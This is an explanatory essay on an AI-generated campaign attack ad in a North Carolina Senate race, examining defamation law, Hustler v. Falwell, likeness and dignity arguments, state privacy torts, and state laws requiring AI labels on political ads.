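Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a Louisiana candidate repeated a false accusation in a televised speech without checking it. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour, holding that a plaintiff must show that the speaker made the statement despite serious doubts about it.

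A recent North Carolina case shows the difficulty this causes. Mark Robinson sued CNN for $50 million over a report linking him to posts on a pornographic website. The Assembly explained that he would have had to show that CNN knew the allegations were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Robinson argued that CNN was biased and had published despite his denials. CNN replied that its story detailed how reporters had connected him to the posts. Robinson later dropped the suit.

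After Fox News settled a defamation suit over the 2020 election, the journalism institute Poynter noted that Supreme Court Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch were on record as open to overturning the rule. Poynter doubted that they would easily find a majority.

The AFSC claim is the part of Lee's ad most exposed to a defamation suit. It is a factual claim that the charity supported Bichler, and it is probably false. A court might still doubt that it harmed her reputation enough, since it accuses her of having objectionable supporters, not of misconduct. The larger obstacle would be proving actual malice. Although the screenshot does little to support the claim, it is quite good evidence that somebody in Lee's campaign believed it. If a researcher misread a search page, that was careless, but under *St. Amant* carelessness alone is not actual malice.

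Bichler's cease-and-desist letter might have changed this. After that, Lee knew she denied the link, and he told Port City Daily that his team was looking into it. A denial does not prove a claim false, as Robinson's case illustrates. But if Lee's team had checked, found nothing and kept running the ad, Bichler could have argued that the team had serious doubts by then.

The socialism claim would be a weak basis for a suit. "Recruited" is close to the truth, and people in American politics use "socialist" as an insult so often and so loosely that a court would probably treat it as opinion.

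A defamation claim based on the picture would be weaker still. Viewers do not take the twisted pose as a statement of fact, so it cannot be proved false, and the believable parts of the footage do not make her look bad. The claim would fail because the image is absurd, not because AI has any special protection. A realistic deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe could be defamatory, because viewers would take it as a statement that she took one.

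WHQR's writer suggested to John Coleman, the lawyer at FIRE, that the brain might process a lifelike AI video differently from a cartoon, so even a satirical video could fall outside protected speech without meeting the definition of defamation. Coleman rejected this idea, describing it as "de facto defamation" for using AI at all. He pointed out that the printing press, photography and radio had also made bad speech faster to spread and harder to check. Bichler complained that the images were disturbing, but defamation requires that somebody believe something false.

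### Lee's own lawsuit over a campaign ad

Lee had himself been the subject of a political ad that led to a defamation lawsuit. In 2022 his opponent, Marcia Morgan, ran a television ad called "Serving Others". Carolina Journal's *Defamation lawsuit over controversial political ad in NC Senate race settled* quotes its central claim, that "Lee used his political position to serve real estate clients". The ad said he had obtained rezoning and permits for big developers against the advice of city planners. It referred to The Avenue, a large mixed-use development that Wilmington approved in 2018.

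Like the AFSC claim, the accusation had some truth in it. City staff had expressed concerns about the project, including its effect on traffic, and Lee represented real estate clients as an attorney. But the claim that he had used his Senate seat to get his way was disputed. Wilmington's mayor, Bill Saffo, categorically denied that Lee's position had influenced the city's decision.

Lee and his law firm sued on 3 October 2022, about a month before the election. They argued that the ad, directly or by implication, "falsely charges Mr. Lee with committing felonies" and damaged him and the firm professionally. They asked the court to order the ad off the air at once. Lee's lawyers also sent cease-and-desist letters to local television stations, including WECT and WWAY, according to WHQR's *Sen. Michael Lee files suit against Marcia Morgan to block campaign ads* (2022).

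Judge Phyllis Gorham refused to block the ad, though the courts let the suit go ahead. Morgan agreed to stop running the ad but called Lee's request "a political stunt" and said she stood behind her facts. Lee won the election by just over 1,700 votes.

Lee and Morgan settled in September 2023. WHQR's *State Senate candidates settle defamation suit* (2023) reports that Morgan publicly regretted that her accusations "were not based in actual facts". She said she had followed the guidance of staff and consultants from the Democratic caucus in the state Senate, which did not respond to the station's request for comment. The settlement reimbursed Lee for the cost of the lawsuit. He said he had a thick skin about attack ads, but that his opponents had "knowingly and falsely" accused him of crimes, which in legal terms is an allegation of actual malice.

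Lee had a stronger case against Morgan's ad than Bichler would have had against his. Morgan's ad accused him personally of abusing his office, and he could point to a denial from the mayor. Lee's ad said only that objectionable groups supported Bichler. But Lee complained that Morgan's campaign could not support a factual claim, and his own campaign could not support the AFSC claim either. "Serving Others" would have passed his test for AI ads, which is whether voters believe a fabricated event happened.

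The remedy is also slow. In the Morgan case, Lee got his admission almost a year after he sued and more than ten months after the election. Other North Carolina candidates have waited far longer. The Associated Press (2014) reported that Roy Cooper, then the state's attorney general, had settled a suit over a television commercial from his first campaign for the job. A family of Raleigh lawyers had sued nearly 14 years earlier. Cooper apologised, and he, an aide and their insurers agreed to cover $75,000 in costs.

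Bichler objected to the AFSC claim about ten weeks before election day. If she had sued at once and her case had moved as quickly as Lee's, she could have expected a settlement in late summer 2027.

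## Ridicule and the use of a person's likeness

Lee's defence was that his ad fooled nobody, but Bichler also had an objection that applies even if that is true. In a statement printed in WHQR's *Slopping Towards Bethlehem*, she wrote that opposing "the theft of a person's likeness to build a fantasy about her" was a defence of "basic dignity" and not censorship.

### The dignity argument

Bichler didn't set out her reasoning step by step, and part of the complaint came from other people. Some of those who spoke to WHQR thought Lee had unfairly disparaged a woman, a yoga instructor and a small business owner. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

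1. A person's face and body are her own, and nobody should make a lifelike copy of them perform without her consent.
2. Lee's committee made a lifelike copy of Bichler perform in an invented scene, and she had not consented.
3. The scene made a joke of her body and of the work she does for a living.
4. Using someone's body like that treats her as a prop, which is an affront to her dignity even if every viewer knows the scene is fake.
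5. The ad therefore wronged her, whether or not it deceived anyone.

Lee never suggested that he had Bichler's permission, and the ad obviously mocks her. The dispute is over whether he needed her consent and whether this kind of ridicule is an affront or just politics.

People make similar complaints outside politics. According to 404 Media's *LeBron James' Lawyers Send Cease-and-Desist to AI Company Making Pregnant Videos*, lawyers for the basketball player sent a cease-and-desist letter to the creators of an AI tool that let people make videos of him. Nobody could have believed the videos that showed James pregnant, so deception can't have been the main grievance.

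Kirkpatrick (2026) argues in *Deepfakes at Face Value* that a deepfake can wrong someone without harming them, just as a trespasser wrongs a landowner even if he damages nothing. This is a better foundation for the argument than theft, which is not quite the right word because Lee did not deprive Bichler of her likeness. On Kirkpatrick's account, people have an interest in deciding who does what with their image, and an interest in authorship, meaning that whatever others attribute to them is something they really did. This is close to Bichler's complaint that Lee felt comfortable making her body do whatever he chose.

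The part about attribution fits Lee's ad less well, because viewers who know that Bichler never struck the pose don't attribute it to her. That leaves her claim to control the image itself, which is weaker for a candidate for office than for most people.

### Caricature, public life and consent

Americans have ridiculed politicians in pictures since George Washington, whom an early cartoon showed as an ass. In *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, Jackson (2026) interviewed Scott Babwah Brennen, director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, who sees AI parody as a continuation of that tradition but thinks its scale, speed and perhaps realism are new. Politicians also cite the tradition to defend AI videos. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican nominee for governor of New York, posted one of his opponent, Kathy Hochul, gardening with New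 York City's mayor. 404 Media's *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video* reported that he said Americans had used satire in politics since the country's founding.

The age of the practice is a problem for any version of the dignity argument that would condemn ordinary cartoons, though it doesn't make every new form of the practice fair. Kirkpatrick describes one such theory, by the philosophers Story and Jenkins, who argue that knowingly spreading untrue representations of someone without consent violates that person's right not to have their social identity tampered with. A pencil drawing of Bichler tied in a knot would seem to violate that right too.

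Another reply is that people who run for office invite strangers to judge them. Bichler could answer that Lee should have mocked her politics, not her job and her body. Some other AI parodies targeted an opponent's record. The Texas Tribune (2026) described a video by Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, that used AI versions of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping to mock the "voting record" of her opponent, Angelia Orr. As a challenger, Bichler had no Senate votes to mock. Lee's script turned yoga into a political metaphor, with liberals who "lean" and "stretch", but viewers learned nothing from it about what she would do in office. Still, voters are entitled to consider what a candidate does for a living, and Lee would presumably have had to accept similar jokes about his work as a lawyer.

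It is harder to say whether the ad demeaned Bichler as a woman. Makers of AI ads also ridiculed men's bodies in 2026, showing Graham Platner shirtless and James Talarico in a dress. These examples are too few to show whether women are ridiculed this way more often or harmed more by it.

The most practical reply is that few politicians would give satirists permission if it were required. The AI ad about Marsha Blackburn suggests how politicians might use a right to refuse. Axios' *Sen. Blackburn fights AI-generated attack ad* (2026) called the image of her "obviously AI-generated" and reported that the group behind the ad had spent nearly $500,000 on airtime around Nashville. Her lawyer wrote to the group on 27 July, complaining that the ad falsely accused her of taking bribes. Nashville Scene reported that Comcast and Viamedia had pulled the ad a day later. If Blackburn had a general right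 over her likeness, her lawyer could have objected that she had not agreed to appear, without having to argue that the accusation was false.

Bichler objected to the use of a deepfake and did not ask for a veto over criticism. She wrote that anyone with something to say about her should have the courage to say it "without hiding behind a deepfake". Lee could still have commissioned a cartoon under that rule. The worry that politicians would veto criticism is a good reason to reject a right over every depiction of a politician, but a weaker reason to reject a right over lifelike AI depictions alone. That narrower right makes sense only if a lifelike AI figure differs from a cartoon in a way that matters.

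### *Hustler v. Falwell*

The leading American case on cruel parody of public figures is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). In November 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a mock advertisement for the liqueur Campari that targeted Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister and political commentator. In real Campari ads, celebrities were interviewed about their "first time", an obvious double entendre for their first taste of the drink. *Hustler* put Falwell's name and picture on an invented interview in which his first time was drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom labeled the ad a parody that was not to be taken seriously.

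Falwell sued for libel, invasion of privacy and intentional infliction of emotional distress (outrageous conduct that causes severe suffering). The trial judge rejected the privacy claim, and the jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably take the interview as fact. But the jury awarded him $100,000 for emotional distress, plus $50,000 in punitive damages each from the magazine and its publisher, Larry Flynt.

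The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award without dissent. It held that a public figure can't recover damages for emotional distress over a publication like this one unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The parody contained no such statement, since no reasonable reader would have believed it.

Falwell had argued that falsity did not matter, because *Hustler* had intended to hurt him and had done so outrageously. Chief Justice William Rehnquist replied that political cartoonists often intend to hurt people, and that their work often depends on "exploitation of unfortunate physical traits", citing Lincoln's gangling posture and Theodore Roosevelt's teeth. If intent to hurt were enough, cartoonists would be liable for ordinary work. A test of outrageousness would also let jurors punish speech because they disliked it.

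Rehnquist, writing for the Court, called the parody "at best a distant cousin" of the great political cartoons and thought public debate would probably lose little without it. But he doubted that anyone could write a principled rule separating such parodies from those cartoons.

A parody becomes legally safer as it becomes more absurd, because a believable falsehood can damage a reputation in ways that later corrections don't easily repair. When nobody believes a parody, the remaining injury is offence, and the First Amendment generally doesn't let the government punish political speech for being offensive.

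If Bichler sued for emotional distress over the twisted pose, she would almost certainly lose under this ruling, because she was a candidate for office and the pose is even less believable than Falwell's interview. Neither Lee's wish to make her look silly nor the mockery of yoga would help her case. Viewers could believe the opening stretches, but those shots would cause a yoga teacher little distress. The narrator's claim about the American Friends Service Committee is a statement of fact, so it falls under defamation law and this ruling would not protect it.

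The decision leaves some room for Bichler's objection. *Hustler* attached invented words to a picture of Falwell, not to a moving copy of him. The ruling also concerned emotional distress, and Rehnquist noted that the Court had not required actual malice in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), in which a performer sued a television station for broadcasting his entire human cannonball act. A claim about the use of someone's likeness therefore raises a separate legal question. *Falwell* also limits only what courts may punish, so Lee could have acted within his rights and still treated Bichler badly.

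### Whether an AI figure is another kind of cartoon

Benjamin Schachtman, who wrote WHQR's piece, first thought that Lee's ad should surely be illegal. He called John Coleman at FIRE to test that reaction. Schachtman accepted that the First Amendment protects the editorial cartoons in a local newspaper, *The Pender-Topsail Post & Voice*, regardless of how he feels about them. He reasoned that if AI is another tool, then what it makes is another cartoon, "even if it's a disturbingly realistic one".

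Schachtman suspected that lifelike AI images differ in kind from cartoons, and guessed that the brain processes the two differently. Coleman was sympathetic but saw AI as one more in a line of new technologies. Schachtman thought that made sense but still felt that AI was "a new beast, somehow".

Neither man cited research on how people process such images. Even if Schachtman's guess is right, he would need a further argument, because people may well respond differently to photographs and drawings too, and the First Amendment protects both. Pictures can also be powerful without being realistic. Rehnquist thought cartoonists had achieved effects with presidents' features that no photographer or portrait artist could have.

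Schachtman had better evidence in the 2024 ad against Mark Robinson. He could not recall anyone in either party worrying about the ethics of using Robinson's likeness. The pictures in that ad were crude, while those in Lee's were lifelike, so the realism may explain why people were more disturbed in 2026. Other possible reasons are that the Robinson ad relied largely on inflammatory things he had really said, and that people had two more years to get sick of AI slop before they saw Lee's.

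Federal judges have so far tended to agree with Coleman. In October 2024 a judge in California blocked a state law on election deepfakes after Christopher Kohls, who made the Kamala Harris video, challenged it. Goldman (2024) quotes the judge's description of online videos and posts as the "political cartoons of today", which the First Amendment protects whatever the medium. Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California's Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional* shows that the judge also quoted *Falwell* on the history of caricature in the same order. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) reported that a court struck down a similar law in Hawaii.

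These cases don't fully resolve Bichler's objection. California's law covered content that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record, so the judge did not have to decide whether a lifelike depiction can wrong someone even when it fools nobody.

### Five versions of the joke

Changing one feature of Lee's ad at a time makes it easier to see what people object to.

If Lee had paid an artist to draw Bichler with her leg curled around her arm, the drawing would have made the same joke about her body and her trade, also without her consent. Some people would find it unkind, but few would call it the theft of her likeness. If the drawing is acceptable, ridicule and lack of consent alone do not make the AI version wrong.

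Lee could have hired a lookalike instead. Brennen thinks that if deception is the concern, the same rules should cover AI, Photoshop and actors. But an actor makes some difference to the dignity argument. Bichler might be just as annoyed, but nobody would be operating a copy of her. The body on screen would belong to someone who had agreed to be there, could refuse a humiliating instruction, and had physical limits.

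The AI figure in the real ad removed those limits, and viewers saw what looked like Bichler herself. Kirkpatrick would object at this point, because he accepts artistic depiction but not "algorithmic simulation", which uses a person's biometric features as raw material. His distinction depends on how someone made the image, but Bichler was disturbed by what she saw. She would presumably find the same moving figure just as disconcerting if a skilled animator had made it by hand, which suggests that realism matters more to her complaint than AI does. Because realism comes in degrees, it is hard to draw a line between caricature and simulation.

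A deepfake can also put a lifelike figure in a believable scene. An ad in Kentucky's Republican congressional primary came close to this by showing Representative Thomas Massie in a romance with two Democratic congresswomen. The Washington Examiner reported that parts of it had realistic-looking footage of the three walking, dining and laughing together. The ad opened with a notice that it was satirical and AI-made. A believable scene is more likely to mislead, and *Falwell* protects it less if viewers take it as fact, but it isn't necessarily more degrading. A fake video of Bichler quietly taking a bribe would be far more deceptive than Lee's ad but less insulting to her body.

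Most people would condemn the ad if it had put Bichler's likeness in a sexual scene, even if it were clearly labelled as fake and fooled no one. Kirkpatrick discusses a starker case, first described by the philosopher Carl Öhman, in which a man makes a pornographic deepfake that nobody else can ever discover. Öhman asked why this should be wrong if a private sexual fantasy is not, and found part of the answer in pornography's role in the oppression of women. Kirkpatrick objects that such a deepfake of a rich, powerful man would wrong him too, but admits that some people don't share this intuition and that he cannot force it on them. *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* proposes a general right against being simulated. It exempts private imagination, arguing that a simulation turns someone's identity into an interactive object outside the user's mind. Viewers could not interact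 with the Bichler in Lee's ad, so the proposal applies to it only loosely.

The sexual version is a serious problem for Lee's position. If it would be wrong even when it deceived no one, then deception can't be the only thing that can make a deepfake wrong. But this gives Bichler only limited help, since the sexual version is so bad largely because it is sexual. Federal law already treats such images separately. Since 2025, the Take It Down Act has made it a crime, in many circumstances, to publish a realistic fake intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent. An impossible yoga pose is much less degrading, and closer to the drawing.

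### What North Carolina law offered Bichler

Without a statute on AI likenesses in campaign ads, Bichler would have had to rely on judge-made privacy law. Many American courts recognise four kinds of privacy claim: appropriating someone's name or likeness, intruding on their seclusion, publicising private facts about them, and placing them in a "false light". North Carolina allows only the first two. The North Carolina Press Association describes the state's position as outside the American mainstream.

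The appropriation claim, also called misappropriation, comes from *Flake v. Greensboro News Company* (1938). In March 1936 the *Greensboro Daily News* ran an advertisement for a bakery's bread and a touring revue, the Folies de Paree. The advertisers meant to show the revue's leading lady, Sally Payne, but the newspaper mistakenly printed a photograph of Nancy Flake, a radio singer, in a bathing suit. Flake sued, and a jury awarded her $6,500.

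The state Supreme Court overturned the award. It found no libel, because recommending bread or appearing in a revue was not disgraceful. But for the first time it let a person sue over the unauthorised use of her photograph "in connection with an advertisement or other commercial enterprise". She could win nominal damages without proving a loss, and a court order if the offender persisted. The court sent the case back for a new trial, but the lawyers settled on a final judgment of $1 plus court costs, according to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources (2016).

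Bichler could have made a reasonable argument from *Flake*, because a campaign ad is an advertisement and Lee's committee used her likeness for its own advantage. The North Carolina Press Association summarises the test as using someone's name or likeness without permission for one's own benefit, which could include winning votes.

However, the court's reasoning in *Flake* was about commerce. Justice Barnhill explained that a well-known person's endorsement helps to sell goods, so the person's name and face have a value that others may not take without consent. Lee was not selling anything, and he used Bichler's face to put voters off her rather than to profit from her appeal, as an advertiser who steals an endorsement would.

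Barnhill left open how the right would apply to people in public life, including whether a newspaper that may print someone's picture beside praise may also print it beside truthful criticism. He was also writing about a photograph, so a court would have to extend the rule to a generated figure. That might be fairly easy, since he also referred to a person's "face or features". The First Amendment would be a bigger obstacle. *Zacchini* would not help Bichler much, because the station in that case broadcast the whole act that the performer sold to audiences, while Lee's ad does not substitute for a class at Wilmington Yoga.

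Even if Bichler had won, she might have received only a dollar, as Flake did, unless she could prove financial loss. Barnhill wrote that the law does not compensate "mere hurt or embarrassment alone", which is close to the harm that the dignity argument describes. An order to stop the ad would have been more useful, but judges are reluctant to block political speech before an election. Lee failed to get such an order against Marcia Morgan in 2022.

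In 1938 Bichler might have had another option, a libel claim based on ridicule. The *Flake* court said that a caricature could be libellous if it exposed someone to ridicule or damaged them in their trade. It discussed a 1936 federal case, *Burton v. Crowell*, about a picture that made the plaintiff "a preposterously ridiculous spectacle". The U.S. Supreme Court's later rulings on public figures barred candidates from bringing that kind of claim.

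A false light claim lets people sue over publicity that gives a highly offensive false impression of them, even if it does not damage their reputation. North Carolina's Supreme Court refused to recognise such claims in *Renwick v. News & Observer* (1984). Hayden Renwick, an associate dean at the University of North Carolina, had sued two newspapers over an editorial that, he said, made him look like an extremist and a liar. The court reasoned that false light claims would largely duplicate libel claims and, where they went further, would add to the tension between privacy law and free speech. Justice Meyer dissented on this point, arguing that libel law protects a person's good name, while privacy law protects the right "to be let alone". The right to be let alone is nearer to what Bichler was defending.

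The rule against false light claims has lasted. The North Carolina Press Association's *Media Law Handbook* cites *Burgess v. Busby*, a 2001 decision in which the state Court of Appeals repeated that North Carolina does not recognize them. Syfert's *Renwick v. News & Observer Publ'g Co*, an annotated copy of the opinion, lists a February 2025 federal appeals court decision that quotes *Renwick*'s refusal to recognize the claim, and state business court rulings from 2026 that cite the case.

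*Renwick*'s rejection of false light claims probably made little difference to Bichler. A false light claim requires a false impression, and viewers who understood that the pose was fake did not form one. In states that allow the claim, the U.S. Supreme Court has also required proof of actual malice in cases about matters of public interest. The lack of a false light claim would matter more to a candidate shown in a deepfake doing something believable and offensive but not quite defamatory.

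The California judge struck down that state's deepfake law for good in August 2025, partly on the ground that people already had other remedies. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) lists privacy torts, copyright infringement and defamation among them. That reasoning is less convincing in North Carolina, where two of the four privacy torts don't exist and it is unclear whether the appropriation tort covers a campaign ad.

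## Labelling AI in campaign ads

Bichler and Lee agreed on very little about the ad, but both thought campaigns should disclose their use of AI. Lee told WHQR that he had included a disclaimer "because it's the right thing to do". Bichler wrote that asking for honesty about how someone made a message "isn't a restriction on free speech".

Lee and Bichler probably had different rules in mind. Lee wanted North Carolina "to regulate the deception, not the tool", and since he thought his ad deceived nobody, the law he described might not have applied to it. Bichler objected to the ad even though it had a label. A disclosure law allows AI-made political content but requires an AI disclaimer, so anyone drafting one has to decide whether an obvious joke needs a label.

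### Senate Bill 88

WHQR reported that Lee had co-sponsored Senate Bill 88 three years earlier and that it would have required disclosure on any campaign ad with AI-generated content, but both points need some qualification. When Lee signed on, the bill dealt with absentee ballots, not AI. Ballotpedia's *Election legislation roundup* (2023) lists him among 20 Republican sponsors of what was then the "Election Day Integrity Act".

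The bill made no progress for 16 months. On 20 June 2024 a Senate committee replaced its entire text, according to the bill history in the UNC School of Government's *Various Elections Changes*, and the new text included a section on AI. Lee voted for this version six days later. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #620* (2024) shows that it passed 28–19, with every Republican present in favour and every Democrat present against. Lee therefore supported an AI disclosure rule, but as one of 28 senators voting for a broad elections bill.

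The AI section applied to political ads made wholly or partly with generative AI, and only if the content did at least one of these things:

- appeared to show an individual performing an action that did not actually occur
- was created to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue
- gave a voter false or misleading information

The sponsor of such an ad would have had to state that its content "has been edited or created in whole or in part" with generative AI. On television, the statement had to appear as on-screen text. Leaving it out would have been a Class 1 misdemeanor, the second most serious class in North Carolina. According to Axios' *NC looks to regulate AI use in political ads* (2024), the rule covered only television, print and radio.

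Under the bill Lee voted for, his ad would have needed the label if it ran on television, as Bichler said it did. The ad showed her doing something she never did, and the summaries of the bill mention no exception for satire. Lee's joking disclaimer gave viewers roughly the information the bill required, but not in the required wording. Read strictly, the bill would have made the ad a misdemeanor without that wording, though Lee could have kept the joke beside it.

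The bill would also have applied to the printed mailers in which Bichler wasn't sure she recognised herself. If the AI figure in them was doing something no real person had done, the mailers would have needed a label whether or not the figure was meant to be Bichler. The Senate had replaced "real person" with "individual" in the bill.

The House never voted on Senate Bill 88. Axios reported that the bill lacked bipartisan support because it would also have made more controversial changes to election law. These included computer checks of the signatures on absentee ballots and challenges to ballots cast by people who had died or were serving felony sentences.

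The House's own AI bill would have required the words "This advertisement was created using artificial intelligence" on any political ad made even partly with AI, according to *House Bill 1072*, a legislative staff analysis (Sammons and Churchill, 2024). It covered websites, social media, emails, texts and automated calls, and carried the same penalty. The House passed it 111–0 on 27 June 2024, a day after the Senate had also voted for AI labels, but it then died in a Senate committee, according to LegiScan's *Require Disclaimer/Use of AI in Political Ads* (2024). North Carolina still had no law requiring AI labels on political ads when Lee's ad appeared two years later.

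### How a disclosure law works

WHQR reported in September 2026 that 31 states had passed laws on AI in political messages, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Of these, 28 required disclosure and three prohibited some deepfakes. Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026), citing the NCSL in August, put the number of states with laws in effect at around 29.

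Michigan's disclosure law, which Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed in late 2023, is unusually specific. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal information site, it covers any paid political ad containing an image, audio or video generated "in whole or substantially" with AI. The ad doesn't have to be deceptive or show a real person.

The label must say that AI generated the ad wholly or substantially, but campaigns can choose the wording. In a video with sound, the label must appear on screen for at least four seconds, in letters at least as large as most of the other text. Someone must also read it aloud clearly for at least three seconds at the beginning or end. The written and spoken versions must be in the same language as the ad.

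Whoever creates, first publishes or first distributes the ad is responsible. A television station paid to run it is exempt, and so is a website or newspaper with a written policy telling advertisers that they must label AI. Someone who only shares the ad later isn't covered. The fine is at most $250 for a first violation and $1,000 for each later one. Those are small sums for a campaign like Lee's, although each unlabelled ad is a separate violation.

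Michigan exempts satire and parody from its labelling requirement, and Lee would have had a good argument that his ad qualified. If a court disagreed, the wording of his label might have been close enough to what the law requires, but he would have had to show it for four seconds and have someone say it aloud.

A companion Michigan law, also reproduced by FindLaw, prohibits some materially deceptive AI media in the 90 days before an election unless it carries a disclaimer. The disclaimer must tell viewers that the media has been "manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or conduct that did not occur. In a video, it must stay on screen throughout. Anyone who made the fake by editing an existing recording must also say where to find the original. Under the disclosure law, by contrast, a missing label leads only to a modest fine.

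The senator Aric Nesbitt, then running for governor of Michigan, turned the required notice into a joke in June 2026. In his ad, an AI-generated likeness of the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, told viewers that "Michigan law requires me to tell you" that AI had made the video. The likeness then recited most of the companion law's suggested wording. Viewers still learned that the video was AI-generated, so a comic tone alone need not make a disclaimer inadequate.

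Other states have different labelling rules. Wisconsin requires the words "Contains content generated by AI" at the beginning and end of an ad, with a penalty of up to $1,000 per offence, according to StateScoop's *Wisconsin requires labeling of AI-generated materials in campaign ads*. California requires political committees to include the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. New York requires a statement that the image, video or audio "has been manipulated".

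A few states also require labels in an ad's metadata, information stored in the file that viewers don't normally see. WHQR named Colorado and Utah, and *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* adds Washington. A platform or reporter can check metadata automatically, even if the visible notice is easy to miss. But a metadata label doesn't inform people watching the ad on television, and it usually disappears when someone records the screen and reposts the clip.

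The laws differ most in which ads need a label. The table shows how six laws and bills would apply to Lee's ad, including the two North Carolina bills that failed.

| Law or bill | Ads that need a label | Would Lee's ad need one? |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina Senate Bill 88 (failed) | Television, print and radio ads in which generative AI shows an invented action, targets a candidate or misleads voters | Yes |
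| North Carolina House Bill 1072 (failed) | Any political ad made even partly with AI | Yes |
| Wisconsin | Campaign ads with audio or video substantially produced by generative AI | Probably, but not if it ran only on social media |
| Michigan | Paid ads generated wholly or substantially by AI, except satire and parody | Probably not |
| Oregon | Campaign material a reasonable person would take as real, except satire and parody | Probably not |
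| New York | Political messages the distributor knows are materially deceptive, except satire and parody | Probably not |

Lee deserves some credit for labelling his ad, since several states with disclosure laws would probably have let him run it without a label. His use of a label also suggests that these laws would have changed little about this dispute. Bichler objected to what the ad did with her body, and the lack of evidence for the narrator's claims had nothing to do with AI.

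### Enforcement

States have brought few cases under these laws. Michigan officials had received only one campaign finance complaint about undisclosed AI since the state's law took effect in 2024, according to *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* (Hermani, 2026). The complaint concerned an ad attacking Bridget Brink, a Democratic candidate for Congress, which appeared to place footage of her on a folder on Donald Trump's desk. The group behind the ad, Michigan Values PAC, denied using AI. A disclosure law doesn't help much with such a denial unless investigators can find out how the group made the ad.

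The complaint also exposed a gap in Michigan's disclosure law. The law's text mentions candidates for federal office, and the lawmakers who wrote it meant it to cover them. But a spokesperson for Michigan's Department of State told Bridge Michigan that the campaign finance act containing the law excludes federal candidates from its definition of "candidate". The department was not applying the disclosure rule to them, though it was still considering whether the law might apply to other groups that spend money on federal races.

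Another Michigan dispute involved deepfakes of a candidate named Tunney before a special primary for the state Senate on 3 February 2026. He called the videos unlawful and said the state police were investigating, Michigan News Source reported. The attorney general's office said it had no investigation of its own at the time. By then Tunney mostly needed voters to know the videos were fake, which a later fine or prosecution could not achieve.

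Unlabelled AI videos of Democrats are testing Oregon's law more directly. Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican congressional primary in May 2026, had posted them on social media. In one, Representative Janelle Bynum gives a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. In another, Bynum has claws and Governor Tina Kotek has glowing red eyes as they menace children in what looks like a Satanic ritual. The second video had over 300,000 views on Facebook by early July, according to *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026).

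On 15 May, Mary Doyle, a Democratic candidate in another district, had asked the state to investigate. If investigators conclude that Lockwood broke the law, they can take him to court, where a judge could fine him up to $10,000. Lockwood denies any violation and calls the law unconstitutional. He also notes that the law exempts satire, and seemed ready to argue that nobody could mistake his videos for real events.

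Lee made essentially the same defence, but for an ad he had labelled. Lockwood has a decent argument under Oregon's definition, which covers only depictions that a reasonable person would believe. Commenters under both videos quickly pointed out the use of AI. If Lockwood wins on that ground, campaigns will know that an Oregon ad can show a lifelike opponent in a degrading scene without a label, provided the scene is absurd enough.

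Oregon was also investigating whether a candidate for the Deschutes County Commission had used AI-generated images of herself. Disclosure laws can cover flattering pictures as well as attacks.

In New York, the state Democratic Party asked the Board of Elections to investigate Bruce Blakeman's gardening video of Kathy Hochul and Zohran Mamdani, which imitates a prescription drug commercial. The law requires a label if the person distributing the video has "actual knowledge that it is materially deceptive", 404 Media reported. Blakeman defended the video as satire. Its scenes are less absurd than Lockwood's, since two politicians could easily garden together, but the imitation of a drug commercial makes it clear that the video is a joke.

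None of these laws covers every ad. Wisconsin's does not apply to social media, so Representative Derrick Van Orden could legally post a video there in which a woman resembling his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, orders "peasants" to vote for her. His campaign told Wisconsin Public Radio that a notice about AI appeared directly below the video (*AI Deepfakes Hit Wisconsin's Most Competitive Congressional Race*, 2026). A notice below a video is easier to lose than one inside it, because downloading and reposting the clip leaves the notice behind.

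Campaigns also seem to ignore the laws that apply. Wisconsin Public Radio, relying on local reports, described AI attack ads that ran without disclosure in Republican congressional primaries in Tennessee and Kentucky, which both have disclosure laws. The Kentucky example is less certain, because the Washington Examiner described a notice at the start of that ad, which was about Thomas Massie.

By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose it, as Fortune reported that month in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Some of these unlabelled ads were presumably legal because they ran in states with no disclosure rule, and others would have been exempt as satire or because they concerned a federal race. Still, Lee's decision to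 label his ad was unusual.

### The Balkcom ad

An October ad from the other end of North Carolina is a better argument for labels. Jennifer Balkcom, the Republican candidate in the 11th Congressional District, approved the "drag queen barn dance" ad against the Democrat Jamie Ager, and the National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC) paid for it. The ad had no AI disclaimer.

According to Bitzer, the ad opens with the introduction to one of Ager's own commercials, but adds a pride flag behind him and drag queens to the crowd. It then shows Ager dancing with a likeness of Nova, a drag performer from Asheville, at a barn dance attended by adults and children. Nova, who was not running for office, said that nobody had asked her permission to use her likeness, according to *Republicans defend AI drag queen attack ad amid backlash* (Edwards, 2026).

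The NRCC stood by the ad and said Ager had exposed children to inappropriate performances. This seems to refer to the 2019 festival at his family's farm. The festival's public listing advertised the Beer City Sisters, an Asheville drag and advocacy group, alongside puppeteers and fire dancers. But it did not specifically advertise a drag performance or name the two performers the NRCC mentioned. When The News & Observer asked for evidence that either had attended, the NRCC provided none.

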